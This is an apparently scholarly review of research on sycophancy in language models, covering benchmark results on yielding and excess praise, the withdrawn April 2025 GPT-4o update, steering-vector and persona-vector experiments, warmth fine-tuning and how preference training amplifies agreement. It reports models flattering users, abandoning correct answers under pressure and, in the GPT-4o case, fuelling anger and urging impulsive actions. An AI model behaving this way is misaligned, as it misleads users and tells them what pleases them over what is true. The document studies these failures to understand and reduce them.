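The models were not always clearly wrong to agree with the user. In one mild case, a user's parents ask about the user's siblings, and the user tells them about a brother's financial risks and a sister's impulsive spending. The user wonders whether it is natural that the parents trust the user more. Qwen called this healthy and mature. Claude listed warning signs in the user's wording and suggested that the user was taking part in an unhealthy family dynamic. GPT-5 agreed that honesty was natural and gave advice on tact, and its reply still counted as corrective. A sensible friend might well prefer GPT-5's answer to the other two.

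Such generous labelling may help explain why the models look so much better here than in the study by Cheng and colleagues. The prompts were also easier to see through, because Henestrosa and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write them with self-justifying language, whereas the Reddit posters were telling their own stories. Henestrosa and colleagues argue that Claude's perfect record on prompts it had written counts against a bias from familiarity, but a model would also be expected to recognise warning signs it had written itself.

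The tone of the corrections varied a great deal. A classifier trained to detect emotions in text found 8.4 times as much caring in Llama's corrective replies as in Claude's, which contained more disapproval than caring. Four models are too few to establish much about whether warmer assistants are more likely to reinforce the behaviour. Claude never reinforced it, which would fit that pattern, but Qwen did so more often than Llama. The classifier also did not measure concern for the siblings, which is different from caring language towards the user.

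### Excessive praise

Approval of an action mixes yielding with flattery. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured praise separately. They reasoned that whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it and for what. A five-year-old deserves some praise for solving a simple sum, but an engineer deserves very little.

Their method first estimates how far a contribution exceeds what one would expect from that user:

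Performance gap = quality of the contribution − quality expected from the user

The amount of warranted praise rises with this gap along an S-shaped curve, so it levels off for very good and very bad work. Excess praise is whatever remains:

Excess praise = praise given − praise warranted, or zero if the result is negative

The researchers fitted the curve to their own judgements of whether praise was excessive. Two experienced schoolteachers who had not seen the method agreed with those judgements only moderately (.45 on average, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The measure therefore depends partly on its creators' taste. It still predicted the teachers' judgements better than GPT-5.4 did when asked whether a reply was sycophantic.

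The table shows how often four models praised users excessively when the user only made a contribution, and when the user also asked "What do you think?"

| Model | Contribution only | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The study reports an overall rate of 15.1% for GPT-5.4, but the model's rates in the two equally sized conditions average about 11.2%. For the other three models, the average matches the reported overall rate. One of the GPT-5.4 figures must be wrong, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.4 or Claude flattered users more.

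Asking for an opinion made excessive praise more common in every model, but the subject mattered even more. Claude praised users excessively in 0.3% of replies on chemistry and 41.9% of replies on moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek 67.7%. The owner of the soup shop asked for an opinion on a plan that had no answer key to check it against, which is close to the worst case. These assistants reliably refuse harmful requests yet flatter users' moral reasoning this often, so evidently a model can praise a shallow argument about right and wrong without acting on it.

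Most of the excess praise was for what users had produced, such as an answer or an argument, and much less was for their intelligence or effort. The models were especially likely to describe ordinary contributions as insightful or nuanced. Claude described the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" as poetic and contemplative.

This makes flattery harder to separate from yielding than the HEXACO facets suggest. Telling someone their argument is strong is close to agreeing with it, whereas calling them a genius is only a compliment. A model can still do one without the other, for example by calling an essay superb and then rejecting its conclusion.

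The results also bear on whether the praise is calculated flattery, which should vary with the user's influence, or a kind lie, which should vary with the user's fragility. In moral and philosophical conversations, the models praised users at much the same rate however capable the users seemed. The most deserving tenth of conversations warranted about 200 times as much praise as the least deserving tenth, but GPT-5.4 gave only about four times as much, which looks more like habit than strategy. In maths and science, Claude did praise less capable users more often (68% of replies for the least capable and about 51% for the most), as a kind teacher might. Capability is an imperfect substitute for either fragility or influence, so Vennemeyer and colleagues haven't ruled out flattery or kindness.

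Open models did worse than closed ones in both this study and the Dark Triad study. That might suggest that flattery and going along with bad behaviour share a cause, but the two studies tested different versions of the models. A simpler explanation is that some developers spend more on reducing both.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Changing one model and then changing it back is more informative than comparing different models. OpenAI unintentionally ran such a test in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic.

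OpenAI explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, and memory seemed to worsen sycophancy in some cases.

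OpenAI found that, besides flattering users, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Results from the company's automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model.

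OpenAI did not publish refusal rates for the versions before and after the update, so it is unclear whether the update weakened the model's firm limits. The update did pass the safety checks required for release, which focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. Sycophancy therefore became bad enough for OpenAI to withdraw the update even though refusals stayed above its threshold. This is modest evidence that a model can be very sycophantic and still refuse harmful requests.

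The evidence is only modest because a model can get a pass mark despite a small decline. A pass mark also would not show the firmer refusals that the Compassion account predicts, and a test with only one request for the sedative could miss the weakening under pressure that the Compliance account predicts. To tell the two accounts apart, OpenAI would have needed to test both versions on the same harmful requests, with the user complaining after each refusal.

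## Experiments on the internal representation of sycophancy

Transcripts can't show whether yielding and flattery have one cause or two, so some researchers examine models' internal activity. In the open models they have studied, the two behaviours correspond to largely separate patterns, and changing one usually has little effect on the other. It is much less clear which human traits these patterns resemble. The experiments measured agreement, praise and character traits but not refusals of harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about harmlessness.

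### How to compute a steering vector

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an activation. In Qwen 2.5-7B, the model that Geng and colleagues compared with human ratings, each list has 3,584 numbers. A steering vector is a list of the same length that points from one kind of behaviour towards another.

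To make a steering vector for flattery, researchers collect flattering replies and contrasting replies on the same topics. They record the model's activations at a chosen layer, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

Steering vector = mean activation for flattering replies − mean activation for contrasting replies

If both groups cover the same topics, the subtraction removes most of what the topics contribute and leaves what distinguishes flattery from its absence. Researchers can then add the vector while the model is writing:

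New activation = old activation + strength × steering vector

A positive strength should produce more flattery and a negative one less. Too much strength in either direction produces gibberish.

The choice of contrast matters as much as the choice of trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, for example, took its sycophantic replies from descriptions of a character called Alex with an "almost pathological compulsion to please", and its contrasting replies from descriptions of an Alex who "prides himself on intellectual honesty". The resulting vector will contain some dishonesty as well as eagerness to please, whether or not the two are normally connected in the model. Using a merely cold Alex as the contrast would presumably have given a different vector.

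### What cosine similarity shows

Researchers usually compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions:

Cosine = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = .96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0.

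Two long random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. For vectors of 3,584 numbers, about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −.03 and .03. A cosine of .10 is therefore more overlap than chance would usually produce, but still very little.

A cosine between two trait vectors compares directions inside one model, whereas a correlation in personality research compares people. A cosine of .5 between kindness and honesty would therefore not mean that kinder models tend to be more honest, and it might not reflect how the two traits are related in people. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine of .75 between the vectors for "calm" and "dependable" and .64 between those for "outgoing" and "careless", and attributes these figures to stereotypes in the training text.

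The prompts also affect the result. Geng and colleagues usually named a famous character along with the trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning". On the 220 traits where they could compare the two kinds of prompt, the model's pattern correlated with the human one at .78 with names and .64 without. The names may bring in popular impressions of these characters, or they may just help the model act out the trait.

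Two vectors with a low cosine similarity can still have similar effects. *Tracing Persona Vectors* extracted three "evil" vectors, one each from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. Their pairwise cosine similarities were below .5, but in almost every combination, a vector extracted from one format also made the model's output more evil in another.

Overlap between trait vectors can also be useful. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that vectors for the Big Five overlapped, including those for Agreeableness and Openness. Forcing all five to be at right angles to each other made steering much less effective. The overlap may be part of how the model expresses a trait, so removing it to isolate Agreeableness could remove some of the agreeableness.

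### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of whether yielding and flattery are separate. The study, which included some of the researchers who later measured excessive praise, compared three behaviours. Sycophantic agreement is repeating a user's false claim, genuine agreement is repeating a true one, and sycophantic praise is lavishly praising the user, whether the claim is true or false. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, an assistant that calls the user brilliant and gives 5 as the answer shows both kinds of sycophancy.

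The claims came from nine sets of simple material, including sums, city locations and the meanings of Spanish words. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts when the user expressed no view. They introduced the user as a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology so that praise for something as simple as subtracting 12 from 18 would be unwarranted.

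In Qwen3 30B, the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about .99. The cosine fell to about .07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The praise vector's cosine with each agreement vector stayed below .2 in all layers. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The early layers apparently encode that an answer matches the user's, and later layers distinguish agreeing with a truth from agreeing with a falsehood. This later distinction may have little to do with deference and may partly reflect the model's representation of truth, because sycophantic agreement always involves a false answer and genuine agreement a true one. Vennemeyer and colleagues included some replies that wrongly contradicted a correct user, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They leave open how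 sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. The comparison between agreement and praise is cleaner because they varied praise and correctness independently.

They then steered three of the models. The table shows how many percentage points each behaviour changed, averaged over layers, when they steered it directly. The last column shows the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
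|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

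Most of these side effects are tiny. The exception is the last row, where steering praise in Llama changed agreement by 7.9 points, slightly more than sycophantic agreement changed when it was steered directly. The claim in the paper's abstract that each behaviour can change without affecting the others is fair for the Qwen models but too strong for Llama.

The test of praise was also rather artificial. The steered model had to complete a sentence beginning "you are" with a single adjective, and a classifier decided whether the adjective was flattering. This doesn't show how the model would respond to a user's business plan.

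On harder questions, the effects remained separate but became small. Before steering, Qwen3 30B agreed with 49.8% of users' misconceptions in a set that included the belief that there is a secret military base under Denver airport. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered this to 45.3%, and steering towards it raised it to 52.7%. Steering genuine agreement changed the rate by no more than 0.2 points. In conversations where a user kept arguing for a false belief, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model agree about a quarter of a turn earlier, while steering genuine agreement made almost no difference. But both vectors had similar effects on how many times the model changed its position, increasing the number by 0.14 and 0.10.

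These results count against treating yielding and flattery as one behaviour, and so against the account of sycophancy as only high Compliance. They are less decisive about whether the two behaviours come from separate dispositions. Steering might act on two separate expressions of a single tendency to please, just as paralysing an angry person's frown muscles would stop the frown but not the raised voice.

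Other researchers had already steered "sycophancy" successfully with a single vector. This could work even if yielding and flattery have separate directions, because a vector made from a mixture of the two would affect both. If the two directions are at right angles and equally long, their average has a cosine of 1/√2 ≈ .71 with each.

### The closest HEXACO trait

In 2025, Jain and colleagues studied which human traits sycophancy resembles inside a model. They computed vectors for sycophancy and the six HEXACO factors in four small models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 200 contrasting pairs of prompts for each vector.

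The sycophancy vector was most similar to Extraversion. It was also notably similar to Honesty-Humility, but had little or no similarity to Openness, Conscientiousness or Emotionality. The researchers' discussion leaves out HEXACO Agreeableness. Agreeableness must have been less similar than Extraversion, which is surprising because all five trait mixtures the researchers proposed for sycophancy include a facet of Agreeableness.

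The finding counts against the Compliance account, which predicts that HEXACO Agreeableness would rank first. It also counts against the Compassion account, because HEXACO places much of what we call sympathy under Emotionality. The Insincerity account predicts a link with *low* Honesty-Humility, but Jain and colleagues suggest that the observed link arose because modesty amplifies sycophancy, which would put sycophancy nearer the high end of that trait. Their explanation would fit the Politeness account, since polite people tend to score high on Honesty-Humility. However, it conflicts with one of their mixtures, in which low Modesty contributes to strategic flattery.

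This is weak evidence, because sycophancy could closely match one facet of HEXACO Agreeableness without closely matching the whole factor. If sycophancy were identical to Flexibility, and the factor's four facets were equally long vectors at right angles, the cosine between sycophancy and the whole factor would be only 1/√4 = .5. Matches with the facets of Honesty-Humility could be even harder to see at the factor level, because high Modesty and low Sincerity would partly cancel out.

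The similarity to Extraversion may also come from tone, since sycophantic replies, like extraverts, are often enthusiastic. Geng and colleagues' vectors reflected how characters talk more than what they are like, and small models may be especially prone to this. Jain and colleagues call their results preliminary and did not test whether adding a HEXACO vector made a model more sycophantic.

### Three modes of sycophancy

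In 2026 Jain and colleagues moved from broad factors to facets. They wrote descriptions of three sycophantic characters, each with a different reason for agreeing with people, and had Gemma 2 9B play them in 948 situations involving social pressure. In one, a respected doctor praises a patient who has unspoken doubts about her treatment. All three sycophantic characters thanked the doctor without mentioning the doubts, while a neutral character thanked the doctor and raised them.

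GPT-4o mini then tried to identify which character had produced each reply. It chose from five characters, including the neutral one and a bluntly honest one, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table shows the facets behind each sycophantic character, how flattering GPT-4o mini rated its replies on a scale from 0 to 1, and how often GPT-4o mini identified it correctly.

| Character | HEXACO facets | Flattery | Identified |
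|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks warmth | High Gentleness, Flexibility and Dependence; low Prudence | .68 | 48.6% |
| Seeks approval | High Flexibility and Liveliness; low Sincerity | .82 | 72.0% |
| Avoids conflict | High Flexibility and Anxiety; low Prudence | .52 | 18.7% |

The judge was right 57.8% of the time overall, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well (57.5%), but a simple classifier trained on Gemma's activations distinguished the characters perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Jain and colleagues conclude that the three modes produce very similar behaviour but are distinct inside the model.

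The contrast is less striking than it looks because the classifier learned from about 3,000 labelled examples, while the judges had only a written rubric. A classifier trained on the replies might have done better than the judges, who recognised the approval-seeker fairly well even without training. The researchers also recorded the activations just before the model replied, right after it had read a description of the character, so the perfect separation may show only that the model had read three different descriptions.

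To address this objection, the researchers wrote 80 scenarios without any character description, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral ones. A new classifier distinguished the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18, or 58 of 60 scenarios. But the warmth scenarios all involved someone vulnerable who wanted reassurance, the approval scenarios offered a social reward, and the conflict avoidance scenarios featured a hostile person. The classifier may therefore have been distinguishing these situations rather than the modes themselves.

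A better test applies a classifier trained on the character descriptions to the scenarios without them. The classifier was right 58% of the time at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22, compared with 33% for guessing. These results depended on rescaling the two sets of activations separately, without which accuracy was 35% and 45%. The test is also not fully independent, because the approval-seeker's description and its matching scenarios both concern recognition and belonging. Still, this is some evidence that the model represents these social situations similarly to how it represents the three characters.

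The study can't show whether Flexibility underlies all sycophancy, because the researchers included it in all three characters. They described each one, in different words, as adjusting its position to suit other people. The vectors for the three characters shared a strong common direction, which accounted for about 40% of their variation, as we would expect when three prompts contain the same instruction. To test the role of Flexibility, researchers would need a character who flatters people but doesn't change its position to suit them, and would then check whether its vector still shares that direction.

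Jain and colleagues also argue that conflict avoidance is Gemma's default. In 85% of situations, the neutral character's activations were closest to those of the conflict-avoider, although its replies most often resembled the approval-seeker's. If they are right, this is important evidence for the Compliance account. However, the neutral character had its own description, as a balanced person who responds honestly, so it was not the plain assistant. The comparison also included only the three sycophantic characters, so one of them had to be closest. The conflict-avoider's instructions changed the activations least, so its closeness to neutral may only mean that it was the mildest of the three.

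Adding the eight main directions for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced about 98% of the shift in behaviour that the full description caused. For the other two characters, the results varied too much between situations to be reliable. Removing a character's own directions had less than 7% of the effect on its behaviour that disabling the whole layer would have. The model evidently has other ways of producing the same agreement, so deleting a "flattery direction" might not remove flattery.

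### Steering towards sceptical roles

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested whether steering a model towards peacemaker roles increases sycophancy and steering it towards critic roles reduces it, as would be expected if sycophancy were simply an agreeable character. They took vectors for general roles from an existing library, which other researchers had made by subtracting the default assistant's activations from those of a model playing each role. For comparison, they built a vector specifically for sycophancy from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

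The test used 300 philosophical questions. Each began with the user's opinion and offered two answers, one of which matched it. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B chose the user's answer 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B chose it 84%. The test also included a finer score, the logarithm of the odds that the model would choose the user's answer. A fall of about 0.7 in this score halves the odds. The table shows the changes after steering, with rates in percentage points.

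| Vector | Gemma, log-odds | Gemma, rate | Qwen, log-odds | Qwen, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, at the roles' strength | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

Judging by log-odds, the three critical roles achieved on average 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. When compared by the rates instead, the roles were about as good as the vector on Gemma (103%) but clearly worse on Qwen (62%). The Qwen result is also less reliable, because pushing that model in random directions made it less sycophantic too. At the strength used for the purpose-built vector, random pushes lowered Qwen's log-odds by 1.10 on average, more than half of that vector's effect.

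Steering Qwen to agree less didn't appear to make it wrongly contradict people about facts. In a small test of eight true and eight false claims, it answered all sixteen correctly with either the Skeptic or the Judge vector, as it did without steering.

The peacemaking roles did not have the opposite effect. On Gemma, steering towards Peacekeeper changed the log-odds by −0.05, towards Pacifist by +0.10 and towards Collaborator by +0.05. Qwen was already so sycophantic that it had little room to get worse, and strong steering towards Pacifist made it repeat the same phrase. Gemma's result is therefore more useful, and it doesn't suggest that sycophancy is just a matter of a peaceable character. But the default assistant may already be about as accommodating as these roles. A peacekeeper also has two sides to satisfy, so siding with whoever speaks first may not fit the role.

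The experiment illustrates how little the cosine between two vectors reveals about their effects on behaviour. Every role vector had an absolute cosine below .17 with the purpose-built sycophancy vector, so less than 3% of its squared length lay along that vector. Steering with Skeptic nevertheless reduced sycophancy nearly as much as steering with the purpose-built vector. On Gemma, the Judge and Peacekeeper vectors had a cosine of .65 with each other, but only Judge changed sycophancy much. Role names were not a reliable guide to these effects either. On Qwen, steering away from Contrarian, rather than towards it, reduced agreement with users.

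Developers may be able to reduce yielding by making an assistant more sceptical without making it less kind. But Kelkar and colleagues did not measure kindness, praise or refusals, so we don't know whether the Skeptic would still sympathise with the owner of a failing soup shop or refuse to name the sedative.

### Evil and sycophancy

Work on "persona vectors", which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes closest to studying harmlessness directly. Their automated method turns a plain description of a trait into instructions that encourage or discourage it, uses a second model to discard replies that don't show the intended behaviour, and subtracts the average activations as usual. The traits they studied included sycophancy and "evil", meaning a wish to harm, manipulate and cause suffering.

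In human terms, evil combines very low Altruism with very low Straightforwardness. The accounts of sycophancy therefore differ on how sycophancy should relate to evil. If yielding and not exploiting people belong to one trait, as in the Politeness account, a vector for yielding should point somewhat away from evil. If flattery is a kind of manipulation, a vector for flattery should point slightly towards it. A vector that mixes yielding and flattery could show no relation to evil even if both predictions were right.

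*Tracing Persona Vectors* offers some indirect evidence. The researchers extracted vectors for evil, impoliteness, sycophancy and humour from 17 training stages of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. Evil and impoliteness followed parallel paths during training, while sycophancy stayed close to where it started. The researchers suspect that the model's representations of evil and impoliteness are intertwined. This would fit the human Politeness aspect, whose low end includes both aggression and exploitation.

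However, the map is weak evidence about sycophancy. It reduces thousands of dimensions to two, and we can't infer the angle between two vectors from the fact that one moved and the other didn't. We would learn more by steering a model towards sycophancy and counting how often it then helped with harmful requests. Researchers have the tools to do this, because earlier studies cited by Geng and colleagues found directions for both sycophancy and refusal.

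The four traits did not all develop at the same time, but the first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of OLMo's pretraining, long before anyone had rated its replies. A model can therefore represent a sycophant without training on human approval. This is consistent with the view of experts who blame preference learning for sycophancy, because a model can represent how a sycophant talks without talking that way to users.

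In the later stages of training, only the impoliteness vector lost some of its effect when OLMo learned from examples of good replies, while the evil and sycophancy vectors both became weaker when it learned from pairs of better and worse replies. That might suggest that evil and sycophancy share a basis, or the preferred replies may just have been both kinder and less sycophantic.

Results from Apertus 8B, a second open model, support the latter explanation. Evil vectors from most of its pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant, but sycophancy vectors from the same period mostly still worked. This pattern resembles the assistant that praises the soup shop but refuses to name the sedative. However, the evil vectors may have failed for reasons unrelated to why an assistant refuses a user's request.

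## Training experiments: which traits move together

Training an assistant to sound warmer makes it less accurate and more likely to accept users' false beliefs, but has no consistent effect on whether it refuses harmful requests. In the best available test, training models to agree with users barely changed how readily they deceived people or helped with harm. No published experiment has trained the facets of Agreeableness separately, so most predictions from the four accounts of sycophancy remain partly or wholly untested.

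### Warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 32B, Mistral Small, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the rewritten replies.

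The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Warm models made more errors on all four. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions, and averaged 7.4. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages and so presumably describes particular models or kinds of question.

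The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." But warm models also made more errors when there was no belief to agree with. In the same analysis, the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points:

Extra errors due to the user's belief: 11.0 − 6.8 = 4.2 points

More than half of the gap therefore comes from general inaccuracy, and the rest from yielding. All but the smallest model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the models had not simply lost knowledge.

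The Compassion account predicts that a warmer assistant will be less honest in order to spare people's feelings. The general rise in errors fits this account only loosely, because a wrong answer to a trivia question usually spares nobody. The effect of sadness fits better, since someone who lies out of kindness would do so most for a person who sounds fragile. When users said they were sad, the error gap between the warm and original models widened from 7.4 to 11.9 points. It narrowed to 5.2 when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

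To check whether any retraining would have caused these errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone can't explain the results.

It is less clear which part of warmth makes a model less accurate. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reprints the rewriting instructions, which asked for replies like those of the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and for validation of the user's feelings. The training therefore combined kindness with validation, which is often sycophantic in itself. A model trained to be kind without validating everything might have stayed more accurate.

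The warm and original models refused a standard set of harmful requests at similar rates. However, Ibrahim and colleagues had deliberately included warm refusals in the training data, as one of six equally common types of conversation, so that the models would not learn to stop refusing. The experiment shows that training for warmth need not weaken refusals when the data includes them, but it does not show what would happen without them.

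### Blunt users and firmer refusals

Cheung and Yang argue that warmth training does weaken refusals, but their results are mixed. They trained four small models and tested them with 300 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests each model failed to refuse.

| Model | Original | Warm replies | Blunt users | Blunt users and warm, calm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 38.0 | 51.7 | 18.0 | 42.3 |
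| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 56.3 | 22.3 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.3 | 49.0 | 35.7 | 41.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7 | 36.0 | 32.3 | 26.7 |

Training on warm replies made two models worse at refusing and two better. The scoring may have contributed to this, because it counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of about 30 phrases, such as "I'm sorry". If a warm model sympathised with the user and then gave the instructions, its reply could still have been counted as a refusal.

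The last two columns come from the study's main idea, which began with a pilot on the Big Five. Cheung and Yang trained Llama on ten sets of conversations, one for each end of each trait, and the low-Agreeableness set led to the fewest harmful replies. In the main experiments, however, the disagreeable person was the *user*, so the study may not show that a less agreeable assistant is safer. GPT-4o rewrote users' messages to be blunt, sceptical and resistant to social pressure, and in one version left the assistant's replies unchanged.

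All four models trained on conversations with blunt users refused more often than the original models. Cheung and Yang suggest that assistants in ordinary training conversations are both warm and compliant because nobody pressures them. Conversations with blunt users break this link. If they are right, the increase in refusals comes from the situations in the training examples and doesn't require a change in the assistant's own Agreeableness.

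Making the replies warm and calm as well led to more harmful answers in three of the four models, even though the rewriting instructions required GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when necessary. Warmth might make models less safe, but a second test with more indirect attacks showed no consistent difference. The experiments didn't measure yielding or flattery, so a model that refused more firmly could still have praised the chilled-soup shop.

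### How preference data come to reward agreement

Warmth is only one cause of sycophancy. Most of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed attribute it to preference learning, in which models learn from people's comparisons of replies. The classic evidence is a 2023 analysis of Anthropic's comparison data by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and that training a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

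Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Developers often use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply. They then train the assistant to earn higher rewards without changing too much. In an idealised version of this process, the new probability of each reply is proportional to:

Old probability × e^(training pressure × reward)

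Suppose that a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, that every agreeing reply earns one point more than every correcting reply, and that the training pressure is 1. Then:

Old odds of agreeing: .20 / .80 = .25

New odds: .25 × 2.72 ≈ .68

New probability: .68 / 1.68 ≈ .40

The rate of agreement doubles. A model that never agreed with the claim would have nothing for training to amplify.

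The one-point difference in reward comes from comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting reply. The strength of people's preferences matters here as well as their direction. In a standard reward model, each comparison counts according to the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing reply. Imagine nine pairs in which 55% of people prefer agreement (log-odds of .20) and one in which only 5% do (log-odds of −2.94):

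Average: (9 × .20 − 2.94) / 10 ≈ −.11

The reward model would favour correction, although most people preferred agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

The same arithmetic could produce the assistant that praises the soup shop and refuses to name a sedative. Raters may mildly prefer encouragement to criticism and strongly prefer that the assistant refuse to help with poisoning. A reward model that learned both preferences would push the assistant towards both flattery and refusal, even without a human-like trait behind either.

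Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions from an existing sycophancy test in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on these questions and reduced it on the others. Preference learning can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what the reward model has learned.

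Raters might prefer agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistake. The researchers suspect that shared mistakes are most of a problem when people rate replies to their own questions, but they haven't tested this. Thumbs-up ratings, which contributed to the GPT-4o episode, are of this kind.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Preference data can also increase yielding even when none of the examples looks sycophantic. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public training data. They asked it factual questions it could answer correctly, then had the user object to its answers. The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases before preference training and in 32% afterwards.

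The data contained about 260,000 pairs of replies. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and the preferred reply did not give in to a false claim in any of them. In much of the data, a large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the preferred replies and a tiny one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues tested both models, the large one gave in 22.5 times as often.

They then trained OLMo on only this part of the data and found a yielding rate of 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that OLMo learned to prefer the tiny model's replies, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' yielding rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, which suggests that the influence came from many examples, each contributing a little.

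This finding is relevant to the idea that traits come in packages, because OLMo seems to have learned to resemble its preferred teacher in ways the examples didn't obviously show. This is similar to the transfer argument, in which a reply is evidence about the character who gave it, except that the character here is another language model. The larger models in the study were generally more sycophantic, so training OLMo towards the better writer also made it yield more. Human personality gives us no reason to expect a link between writing skill and giving in on chemistry questions.

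The result also counts against the simplest version of the separate-signals explanation, in which side effects appear only where training examples visibly overlap. A defender of that explanation could argue that the replies overlapped in a subtler way. Blank and colleagues did not measure flattery or refusals, so we don't know how much else changed along with the yielding. It would be particularly useful to know whether the model trained with swapped labels still refused harmful requests.

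Most yielding also does not begin in preference training. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories. In one item, somebody has put peanuts in biscuits for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" into the conversation as the assistant's own, had the user disagree, and checked whether the model changed the verdict. They subtracted the changes that followed a neutral remark, because models often abandon a verdict without pressure.

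In most of the training histories, models already yielded to disagreement before post-training. Between that point and release, the median change, up or down, was 0.11 on a probability scale. In OLMo 3 7B, disagreement raised the probability of abandoning the verdict by 0.24 at the end of the first stage of pretraining. This effect rose to 0.59 soon after the developers added examples of people giving instructions.

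Huang and Cai found that full post-training made the same OLMo assistant abandon its verdicts slightly less often. They compared the finished assistant with the pretrained model, while Blank and colleagues compared the versions immediately before and after preference training. Huang and Cai also used moral verdicts that the model hadn't chosen. Their result may be compatible with the one above, because an early stage of post-training could reduce yielding and a later one partly restore it.

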